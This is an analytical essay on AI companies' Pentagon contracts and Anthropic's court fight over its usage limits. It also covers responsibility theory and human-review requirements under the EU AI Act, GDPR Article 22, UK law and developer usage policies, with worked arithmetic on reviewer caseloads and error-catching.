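Google agreed to a looser arrangement in April 2026. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* summarises a report by The Information, which cited a person familiar with the matter. The Pentagon may use Google's models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The contract says the system is not intended, and should not be used, for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". It also gives Google no "right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".

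Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks the phrase "is not intended for, and should not be used for" has no legal weight. In his view, it shows that Google would not welcome such a use, but the department could go ahead without breaking the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, adds that "appropriate human oversight" need not involve a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire. The phrase therefore has the same weakness as the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the contract as reported does not specify who decides what is appropriate.

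Suppose Google learned that the department was running a weapon with no human oversight. If Bullock is right, this would not breach the contract. Google has no veto, and The Information reports that it must help the government adjust the safety filters on request, so it could not easily block the use by technical means either. Google could object in private or in public, and could decline to renew the contract. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, it declined to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied AI to drone footage. Refusing to renew may affect later operations, but it would come too late to stop the one that Google objected to.

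The clause denies Google a veto only over lawful decisions, so Google might also argue that a particular use was illegal. But the department's lawyers would judge that first, and Google would need to know what had happened on a classified network to challenge their judgement. More than 600 Google employees argued in a letter to the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google's representatives could not know how the military was using the technology, and that the only way to avoid being associated with harm was to refuse all classified work.

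OpenAI is in a better position on paper because it keeps control of its filters and can terminate the contract if the department breaks its terms. But to terminate over an autonomous weapon, OpenAI would have to show that the department had ignored a law or policy requiring human control. If it terminated and was wrong about the policy, it might itself be in breach. Termination also can't undo attacks that have already taken place. A company in this position has a reason to settle disagreements quietly, especially after what happened to Anthropic.

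### What the companies agreed to do

The published and leaked clauses mostly concern what the department may do. Contracts released in September 2026 contain more about what the companies promised. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 heavily redacted pages that the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The pages cover the four agreements of July 2025 and some later amendments.

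All four companies agreed to deliver software, advise the department on its AI strategy, take part in simulated exercises with it, and forecast the risks of future models. In return, the department could give them briefings on military missions and test data for military tasks. One stated aim was to refine the models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". A 27 February amendment to OpenAI's contract provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at the commands that run operations.

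Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military technology at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that these terms cast doubt on the companies' supposed limits, because the companies had agreed to help build "autonomous systems" while claiming firm red lines on autonomous weapons. The phrase alone does not prove a contradiction, since a self-driving supply truck is also an autonomous system. But the contracts weaken any claim that a developer merely supplies a general tool without knowing what the customer wants it for. A company that sends engineers to a military command and receives briefings on the command's missions knows far more about the intended use than most suppliers do, even if it never sees a particular target. If the system then fails in a way those engineers could have foreseen, the company shares responsibility.

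The documents reveal much less about supervision. The government redacted all of the "System Oversight" section in the February amendment to OpenAI's contract. The Intercept found no such section in the papers on Google and xAI, but it had not yet received their contracts for classified networks, which may contain one.

A dispute over another OpenAI document shows how hard it is to establish even what the parties signed. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* described a contract text that called for special "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". If OpenAI had accepted this, it would have promised to limit one of the safeguards it claims to control.

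OpenAI denies that it ever agreed to such language. Its spokesperson said the text was an early draft from the department that OpenAI had rejected. The Freedom of Information Act request had asked only for final contracts, and a Justice Department lawyer at first confirmed that this was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and days later told the outlet that the document "was not the final version". The Pentagon also denied that the phrase appears in any active contract with OpenAI.

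The denials may well be true, since both parties agree and negotiations produce rejected drafts. The version OpenAI signed on 27 February has a section with the same heading about "Mission Models", but the government has blacked out its text, so outsiders cannot check. By OpenAI's own account, though, the draft shows that the department asked for models that would rarely refuse.

### Why Anthropic kept two limits

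Anthropic was the only one of the four to lose its place over such terms. In autumn 2025 it was discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil when officials told it to accept "all lawful uses" and remove every restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them, and by January 2026 its policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, which had both been in its military terms from the start.

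The company had different reasons for each. It thought that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, emailed Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, on 15 January. He wrote that the proposed limits came from knowledge of "how these particular models behave" and were not an attempt to second-guess the military's expertise. A developer is well placed to make such a claim because it has trained and tested the model. The objection would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough.

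Anthropic's case against surveillance was only partly technical. The company warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but it also argued that AI makes surveillance possible on a scale that existing law was not written to address. Better models would make the second problem worse. The second argument is a judgment that the law is inadequate, and training a model gives the company no special standing to decide what the law should be.

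Anthropic told the department that dropping the limits would contradict beliefs that had led its founders to create the company. Amodei also offered several times to help the department switch to another supplier if it found the terms unacceptable.

### The argument over a supplier's veto

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Three days later, President Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belonged to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints.

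There is a serious democratic argument for this position. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defense secretary or cut his budget. A private company answers mainly to its owners, customers and regulators, none of whom chose it to set the limits of military force. If each supplier wrote its own rules, what a unit could do in battle might depend on which company's model it had. Some critics of the Pentagon share part of this concern. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that companies should not make decisions in warfare that are ultimately the state's obligations, whether through targeting recommendations or guardrails.

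A practical argument supports the democratic one. A commander who plans an operation around a tool has to know it will work, and even a clearly written limit needs interpretation in unfamiliar cases. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objected to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses of a technology that a mission depends on. The Congressional Research Service cites press reports that Anthropic had asked how the department was using Claude, and that officials took this as a sign the company might try to block uses it disliked.

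Anthropic accepts the main premise, that military decisions belong to the department. Amodei said in his February statement that the company had never objected to particular operations or tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". It argues that the right to decide what an army does is different from a right to make a company supply the means. A government can lawfully decide to build a weapon, but an engineering firm may decline to design it, and the government can then find another firm or do the work itself. The department also knew of the limits when it bought Claude. While they were in force, it granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it the July 2025 contract.

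Anthropic also has a democratic argument on its side. "All lawful uses" defers to the law, but much of the relevant law on autonomous weapons is a directive that the department can rewrite. The Congressional Research Service noted in an April briefing that Congress had not legislated on the department's use of AI models or on their reliability. A company that insists on a limit until Congress acts is resisting the executive branch, and the elected legislature can still overrule it. The weakness is that nobody appointed Anthropic to fill the gap in the meantime. Congress could fill it by writing the directive into statute or refusing to fund certain uses, both of which the briefing lists as options.

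A veto normally lets someone stop a particular decision after another person has made it. Anthropic's usage policy gave the company no such power, because on the classified network the policy was only a contractual promise. The company could set terms beforehand and could decline to supply further versions or renew the contract.

The Pentagon's argument is stronger against refusals trained into a model, since they can interrupt a task at an inconvenient moment. It is also stronger when no other supplier has a comparable product, because a refusal to sell then comes closer to deciding what the military can do. Hegseth believed he had alternatives, but at the February meeting he still gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if the company refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act,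 a law for securing essential supplies, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

### What the two courts decided

Anthropic refused, and Hegseth designated it a risk under two statutes. The D.C. Circuit case concerns 41 U.S.C. § 4713, according to Parloff, who covers the litigation for the legal site Lawfare. The California case concerned 10 U.S.C. § 3252, along with Trump's order that all federal agencies stop using Anthropic's products and Hegseth's order that defence contractors stop doing any business with the company.

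Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by penalising it without prior process. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk and that Hegseth's decision was arbitrary.

Much of her reasoning concerned whether the government believed its own claim. Once the government had backed away from the claim of backdoor access, its only argument specific to Anthropic was that it could not "trust" the company. Yet a few days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Immediately after the designation, the department was still negotiating and wrote "we are very close here". The whole official justification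 was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three measures had already taken place.

Lin's ruling protects a company from punishment for arguing about limits in public, but it does not give Anthropic a right to sell Claude on its own terms. She said the department was undisputedly free to choose its AI vendor, and MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reported that her permanent block on the designation left the department free to pick another supplier by lawful means.

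On 25 September the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government in the case under the other statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act or the Constitution, because balancing the risks of a new technology was part of his job. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found it reasonable to designate Anthropic after its refusal and rejected the retaliation claim. Katsas pointed to the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

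Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk. The judges had been visibly divided at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas worried the model might not work as the government wanted, Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", and Henderson sharply criticised Hegseth's decision.

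The black-box concern applies to every supplier of large language models, as the government had in effect conceded in California. Anthropic differed from other suppliers because it refused to permit two uses and said so openly. Lin saw the designation as a penalty for that criticism, whereas the D.C. Circuit's majority treated the refusal itself as evidence of an operational risk. The two rulings conflict on this point, although each concerns a separate designation.

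In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's designation under § 4713 while the case continued. This did not affect the preliminary injunction Lin had granted in March, because her injunction concerned the measures before her court. The Congressional Research Service wrote, mistakenly, that the refusal undid it. The September ruling likewise left her August judgment in place. Anthropic therefore remains excluded from the military procurement that the designation covers, while Lin's judgment blocks the government-wide ban and the order against all dealings with defence contractors.

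The D.C. Circuit asked whether Hegseth had stayed within his powers, which he could do even if a ban on autonomous weapons was the wiser policy. Neither court had to decide whether Claude is reliable enough to run a weapon or whether a language model may lawfully choose targets, and the rulings did not settle how much control a developer may keep over a model it has sold. But the majority's reasoning gives the department a strong position in future negotiations, because a supplier that insists on a limit could now be treated as a security risk as well as lose the sale.

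On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later 17 former officials, including former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, filed a supporting brief. They argued that the decision governs the whole country because Congress gave that court exclusive jurisdiction over such designations (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). They also objected that the department had never explained why it should have the capacity for mass domestic surveillance or how it could use that capacity lawfully. The case was still open in mid-November, and no ruling on the petition had been reported.

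## What human-review requirements ask for, and when a reviewer is answerable

The military contracts use phrases such as "human control" and "appropriate human oversight", which don't specify what the person has to do. Civilian laws and ordinary commercial terms use similar phrases. In the benefits case, the requirement means that a clerk has to review the software's output before it affects the claimant, and once the man has lost his payment, someone will ask why she approved the decision. Whether it is fair to blame her depends on conditions that long predate AI.

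### Knowledge and control

Aristotle held that force and ignorance can excuse an action, and most later accounts of moral responsibility keep a version of both excuses. On these accounts, to be responsible, a person must have known what she was doing, or been in a position to find out, and must have had enough control to change the outcome. A pharmacist who hands over tablets that the factory packed in the wrong box lacks knowledge, but her ignorance is her own fault if she skipped a check that would have revealed the mistake. A passenger who sees the driver fall asleep knows what is happening but may be unable to reach the wheel.

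The benefits case as described so far leaves open whether the clerk meets these conditions. Suppose she had twenty recommendations to review that morning, and each one opened beside the claimant's full file. Suppose also that the sister's address was on the second page, the clerk knew the region well, and she could reject a recommendation with one click. If she approved the recommendation without looking at the file, she is partly responsible for the lost payment, however badly the developer behaved.

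Now suppose she had three hundred recommendations, the screen showed only "Stop: claimant has left the region", and her manager wanted a written explanation for every rejection. She could still have clicked "reject", but nothing on the screen distinguished this recommendation from the correct ones. She could have saved the man's payment only by luck or by rejecting everything. It would be unfair to blame her much for the result.

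In Baum and Laux's terms, the clerk is a gate on both mornings, but her responsibility differs greatly between them. A rule that only requires her approval therefore does not establish that she is responsible for what she approves.

### The responsibility gap

Sometimes nobody seems to have had the knowledge and control that responsibility requires. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem in a 2004 article, *The Responsibility Gap*. He argued that we traditionally hold manufacturers responsible for building a machine badly and operators responsible for using it badly. A machine that keeps learning after delivery undermines both practices, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do. Matthias thought it unrealistic to expect society to give up such machines, so it would have to face harms for which nobody is responsible under the usual rules.

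Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could make choices they had not foreseen. The commander sent it out but did not control its choice of target. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths.

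One reply is that people who knowingly create or accept the gap are responsible for doing so. We blame a man who lets a dog of unknown temper loose in a playground, even though he cannot know which child it will bite. The benefits agency likewise can predict that its software will wrong some claimants, even though it cannot predict which ones. Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), disputes the premise about control. He argues that commanders do have control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, and that being in command can be enough to make a superior responsible.

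Sparrow considered the suggestion that commanders accept the risk, but thought it unfair to hold them responsible for actions they could not control. His objection has some force where taking the risk was reasonable. Suppose the agency had tested its software carefully, found that it made fewer mistakes than experienced clerks, and given every claimant a quick appeal. If the man still lost his benefit, it would be hard to say that the agency had behaved badly. Yet it could explain the decision to the tribunal and pay him what he was owed. Someone can therefore be accountable and liable even when no one deserves blame.

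The benefits case probably does not contain a gap of Matthias's kind. The mistake came with an update that the developer could have tested, not from anything the model learned after delivery, so someone could have known about it, though not the clerk.

### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven look at how people set up and run the whole system. Their 2018 article, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, takes its central phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many people wanted to require such control but few had defined it. They define it with two conditions, tracking and tracing.

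Tracking means the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. One can test for it by imagining different facts. The agency would have had a good reason to stop the man's payment if he had moved out of the region, but he had only moved within it. After the update, the software produced "stop" in either case, so it no longer tracked the reason that mattered.

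The system here includes the staff as well as the software. The agency's process as a whole would still have tracked the man's entitlement on the morning with twenty files, because a clerk who checked addresses would have corrected the mistake, but it would not have done so on the morning with three hundred recommendations.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in the system's design or use understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. In the benefits case, different people have these two kinds of understanding. The clerk knows that she may have to answer for her approvals, but nobody has told her that the model changed or which mistakes it tends to make. An engineer at the developer may know the model's weaknesses but not know that it is sorting benefit claims. The head of the agency's benefits department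 could have met the condition by insisting on notice of every update and having her staff test each version, but she did neither, so the condition is not met.

On this account, a system can be under meaningful human control without anyone approving each action, if a well-informed person sets suitable limits and answers for the results. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons allows for something similar by placing human judgement in the decision to deploy a weapon. A person can also approve everything a system does without the system being under meaningful human control, as happens on the clerk's busy morning.

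A difficulty with tracking is that somebody has to decide which reasons are relevant. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses Robodebt in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). Under this Australian scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices from the discrepancies. Employees were formally supposed to check the notices, but internal targets rewarded them for the number they issued, and many passed notices on without a proper review. Robodebt may have tracked its managers' reasons rather well. It counts as a failure of control only if the reasons it had to track included the recipients' legal entitlements, as they surely did.

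### What the AI Act requires of a reviewer

The EU's AI Act divides the work of making review possible between the provider and the deployer. In the benefits case, the provider is the integrator and the deployer is the agency. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output correctly. These people must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely.

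Article 26 requires the agency to choose competent overseers and give them authority and support. Together these duties cover much of what the clerk lacked on the busy morning. She would find it hard to interpret the output if the screen gave her only a two-line conclusion, and a manager who discouraged rejections would weaken her authority. The Act places these duties on the two organisations. If she approves carelessly, she may break her employer's rules, but Articles 14 and 26 give her no legal duty of her own.

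The Act does not specify how much time a reviewer must have. An agency could hardly claim that people "effectively" oversee a system if they have three seconds per case, and "support" in Article 26 may include having enough colleagues to share the work. But the same article, as the European Commission's Article 26 page shows, leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so the agency initially sets the caseload and a regulator would have to show that it was too heavy.

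When a deployer uses a system to identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm the identification separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if the requirement seems disproportionate. No comparable rule covers decisions to stop someone's benefits.

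Article 14 also covers automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite evidence that should have led one to reject it. The provider must enable reviewers "to remain aware" of this tendency. A warning at the top of the clerk's screen might satisfy that duty, but a reviewer who is aware of the bias may still fail to resist it. Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto, in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), complain that the Act presumes almost superhuman overseers, who can monitor, detect, interpret, intervene and decide when to stop a system they may not fully understand.

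The Act's rules on review were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a week before that date the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include decisions on public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

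The rules apply to a system already in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that bought its product in 2026 could therefore use it for four years before Articles 14 and 26 applied. A significant design change after December 2027 would bring that date forward, and the agency and its claimants might well disagree about whether a new version of the underlying model counted as one.

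The amendment also weakened a duty that affects reviewers' competence. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough. The European Parliament and Council decided that this burdened smaller firms, so organisations now only have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding.

### When the recommendation is already the decision

The claimant already has some protection under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In each case the person needs safeguards, which Kaczmarczyk (2026), in *Iluzja kontroli* ("The Illusion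 of Control"), lists as human intervention, a chance to state one's view, an explanation and a way to contest the result.

Article 22 may still apply to an agency that says a clerk makes every decision, depending on what the clerk does. According to Kaczmarczyk, courts and regulators expect the person's involvement to be real, which means she must be able to understand the result and change it as well as confirm it.

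The leading judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, named in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the credit score. SCHUFA gave a general description but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

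The court disagreed, holding that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly" in deciding whether to give someone a contract. As Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains, an insufficient score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", so it didn't matter that bank employees took part. On a narrower reading, Article 22 would not have applied to SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked, and OQ could have demanded an explanation only from the lender, which did not know.

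The ruling extends a duty to the organisation whose output effectively settles the matter. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, notes that Article 22 now binds the credit agency as well as the lender. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, means it applies even if the affected person never invokes it.

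The judgment may also apply to the benefits agency. SCHUFA was an independent company that produced scores for its own business, whereas the integrator probably processes claimants' files on the agency's behalf. That would make the agency responsible for both the recommendation and the final decision. If its clerks followed almost every "stop" recommendation, a court could find that the software had made the decisions, despite the clerks' signatures, and that the agency needed a law authorising it to decide this way.

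The court did not set a percentage at which a recommendation becomes a decision, and a percentage alone would be misleading. The EDPS cites an external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendation 95% of the time. This could mean that officers defer to the software or that it is usually right. To tell which, an auditor would have to look at the cases where the software was wrong. In a paper that expressly offers no legal interpretation, the EDPS proposes a cautious default: where reviewers rely heavily on a system, the organisation should treat it as if it were deciding by itself.

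Article 22 could still change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to both the GDPR and the AI Act. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported in August 2026 that the GDPR amendments were not yet law. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* noted that a draft compromise among the member states no longer included the proposal to weaken Article 22.

### The British test

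The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Britain's version of Article 22. Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Whoever applies the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The government can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

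Failing the test has milder consequences in Britain than in the EU. British law generally lets organisations automate significant decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive information such as health data. Organisations must tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it, and give them a way to obtain human intervention and contest the result. If a clerk approved the recommendation without reading it, a British claimant would gain those safeguards but could not object simply because the decision was automated.

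In both systems an organisation has an incentive to describe its reviewers as more thorough than they are, because the special rules on automated decisions do not apply if the review is meaningful. A claimant who wants the protection of those rules has to show that the review was a formality, but the agency holds the evidence for that, such as how long the clerk had the file open and how often she disagreed with the software.

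Guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, goes further than the wording of the statute. *Human review* tells organisations to give reviewers appropriate knowledge, experience, authority and independence, a "manageable caseload" and enough time. It also says organisations should log every override and the reasons for it. The ICO suggests testing whether reviewers will disagree with the AI by giving them deliberately misleading information. An agency that did this would know how often its clerks caught a recommendation that was certainly wrong, which would be better evidence than a policy document.

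### Review terms in ordinary usage policies

AI developers also require human review through their usage policies, the rules that customers accept when they open an account. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 bans automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas "without human review". These areas include employment, credit, insurance and essential government services, so the policy almost certainly covers decisions on unemployment benefit.

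The policy does not specify who must review decisions or what the reviewer must see, and it does not clearly require review before a decision takes effect. An agency could stop payments automatically, have an official look at complaints a month later, and argue that a human had reviewed the decisions, though this would defeat much of the purpose of review.

Anthropic's policy of September 2025 is more precise. For uses it considers high-risk, a qualified professional in the field must review the content or decision before the customer sends it out or makes it final. The customer must also disclose its use of AI, and remains responsible for the accuracy of the result. These requirements cover fields such as law, healthcare, insurance and finance, but apply to consumer services, not to dealings between businesses. The policy doesn't list public benefits separately, though they might come under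 decisions with legal implications. It is also unclear whether the agency's software counts as a consumer service, since only the clerk reads the output and the claimant receives a letter.

The clerk is unlikely to have seen either policy. The integrator opened the account with the developer, so it accepted the terms and has to pass them on in its contract with the agency. If the integrator forgets, the agency may not know that the developer requires review.

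The developer can hardly check whether a review takes place, since it cannot see what the agency does with an answer. It could ask the integrator for records or investigate a complaint, but neither policy provides for routine audits of customers' reviews.

If the developer did discover a breach, its main sanction would be to suspend or close the account. That might be a proportionate response to a firm that ignored the rule everywhere. But an integrator may serve forty agencies through one account, and a developer is unlikely to cut them all off because one office reviews carelessly. Closing the account would not restore the man's payment either.

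The claimant usually cannot enforce the policy because he is not a party to the contract. English law lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it or if the term is meant to benefit him, but not if the parties intended otherwise, and commercial contracts commonly exclude such claims. American courts similarly distinguish intended beneficiaries from people who would only happen to benefit. A review term arguably exists to benefit people like the claimant, but a clause excluding outsiders' rights will normally defeat that argument. He would also have to find out which developer's model the agency used, which is hard when the agency bought the product from someone else.

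The policy might still help him if he sued the agency or the integrator for negligence, because he could cite it as evidence that the industry regards human review as a reasonable precaution. He also has his own rights under the GDPR, and can complain to a regulator or go to court without having signed anything.

The table sets out what each rule requires for a reviewer. The entries for the AI Act describe duties that do not yet apply.

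| Rule | Competence | Information | Time | Power to override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competence and training | Enough to understand the system's limits and interpret its output | No amount given | Yes, including power to stop the system |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Able to assess the result | Enough to understand the basis of the decision | No amount given | Must be able to change the result |
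| UK law, as the ICO's guidance develops it | Knowledge, experience and qualifications | Training and, as an option, standard procedures | Manageable caseload and appropriate time | Authority and independence to challenge |
| OpenAI's usage policy | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Implied by "review" |
| Anthropic's usage policy | Qualified professional | Not specified | Before the decision is final | Implied by "review" |

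### Naming a reviewer and equipping one

All these rules would let an organisation name a person in its procedures, but only some require it to help that person do the job. In practice, firms may do no more than name someone. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams asked for proof of human oversight point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. A chart shows who would have to answer questions, but it doesn't show whether that person could have known that anything was wrong.

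The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 study by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, and real freedom to override the system. They also need "fitting intentions", meaning they are trying to prevent harm to the people affected. The first three conditions correspond closely to the control and knowledge that make it fair to hold a person responsible. The fourth is needed because a well-informed reviewer with full powers may still do what her employer rewards. In experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

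An employment service in Poland shows how a formal power to override can become almost useless. According to the EDPS, between 2014 and 2019 an algorithm sorted jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the classification, but they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A jobseeker in the wrong group could see the adviser who had left him there, but not the managers who had made it difficult for her to help him.

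The EDPS argues that putting a person into the process should not "serve as a means to deflect accountability for the system's decisions", and that supervisors should not become scapegoats when a system fails. If a controller misses a critical alert, investigators should ask why the organisation allowed so many alerts to reach one person, not only why she missed this one. The paper also warns that an organisation that counts on reviewers to catch errors may test its software less thoroughly. A weak review can therefore leave people worse off than if the organisation had admitted that nobody was checking.

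This does not excuse every reviewer, because some have the file, the time and the authority and still approve without reading. The EDPS regards human oversight as one safeguard among several and does not suggest that organisations should do without it.

Suppose the agency's contract required only that "a trained officer must approve each decision". The agency could prove compliance with the clerk's login and the time of her click. A better clause would require the agency to show her the claimant's file, warn her when the model changed, limit her caseload and let her reject recommendations without penalty. If she then approved the "stop" recommendation without reading the file, she would fairly share the blame for the lost payment. Without those conditions, the managers who set her caseload and chose what appeared on her screen would bear more of the blame than she would.

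## How time pressure changes human review: arithmetic and experiments

The ICO tells organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload, and the AI Act will require deployers to support them, but neither specifies a number of cases. An agency can largely work out whether a caseload is manageable before it buys any software, because the time available for each case depends on the number of reviewers, their working hours and the number of cases they receive.

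### What four clerks can check in a day

Average time per case = number of reviewers × working seconds per reviewer ÷ number of cases.

On her busy day, the benefits clerk had 300 recommendations to review. Suppose three colleagues each had as many, and all four could each spend six hours on review. Together they would have 86,400 seconds for 1,200 cases, or 72 seconds per case.

A proper check means opening the file, comparing the claimant's address history with the software's reason and sometimes ringing the claimant. If that takes ten minutes, the four clerks can properly check 144 cases a day, or 12% of them. The agency would need 34 clerks to check them all this way. The clerks can't even spend the full 72 seconds per case looking for mistakes, because they also have to open each file and record each decision. If this takes 20 seconds, they have 52 left.

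The clerks can therefore study a few cases or glance at all of them. Suppose one recommendation in ten is wrong, or 120 in total. If the clerks picked 144 cases at random and checked them perfectly, they would find about 14 of those errors. They would find more by glancing at every case if they caught more than 12% of the errors that way.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI model checked AI-drafted briefs about companies and could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. With one lookup it caught 32% of the faulty drafts, with three it caught 48%, and with nine, enough to check every line, it caught them all. A random lookup would have hit the faulty line only 15% of the time, so the model chose lines better than chance. The experiment used 25 faulty drafts for each number of lookups and gives no direct evidence about people. But the first seconds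 a clerk spends on a file may also be the most productive, if she knows which part to open. In that case a quick review can be worth having, even though the agency could not honestly tell a claimant that someone had studied his case.

*Counting the Bandages* also contains a simple test of whether a full check is worth the time. Checking every line took 27 minutes and a missed error used up ten hours, so a full check saved time overall when more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error (27 ÷ 600). In the benefits case, a full check takes ten minutes and 10% of recommendations are wrong. Assuming the check finds the error, it saves time overall if a missed error uses up more than 100 minutes of staff time. An appeal could easily take the agency longer than that, and this calculation leaves out the harm to a claimant who could not pay the rent.

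In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or just under 15 seconds each. Many went through the answers one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer that the AI marked badly. The clerks could likewise concentrate on changes of address, but only if the developer had told the agency that the update affected address changes.

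### Three steps between an error and its correction

To stop an error, a reviewer has to notice it, override the recommendation, and do so before the output takes effect. The chance that she stops it is therefore a product of three probabilities:

chance of stopping an error = chance of noticing it × chance of overriding once noticed × chance that the override comes in time.

If the three values are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, the clerks notice 48 of the 120 wrong recommendations. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for this agency. In 14 of the 48 cases, the clerks have doubts but approve anyway, perhaps because their manager wants a written explanation for every rejection. They try to reject the other 34, but in three or four of these the clerk had already clicked "approve" and changed her mind only after the evening payment run. The clerks stop about 30 errors, and about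 90 go out with a human approval.

Together, the three values mean that the review stops only one error in four, though none of them looks terrible alone. The clerks would save three or four more claimants if every correction arrived in time, and thirty more if they noticed twice as many errors. An agency that doesn't know which value is low may spend its money on improving the wrong one.

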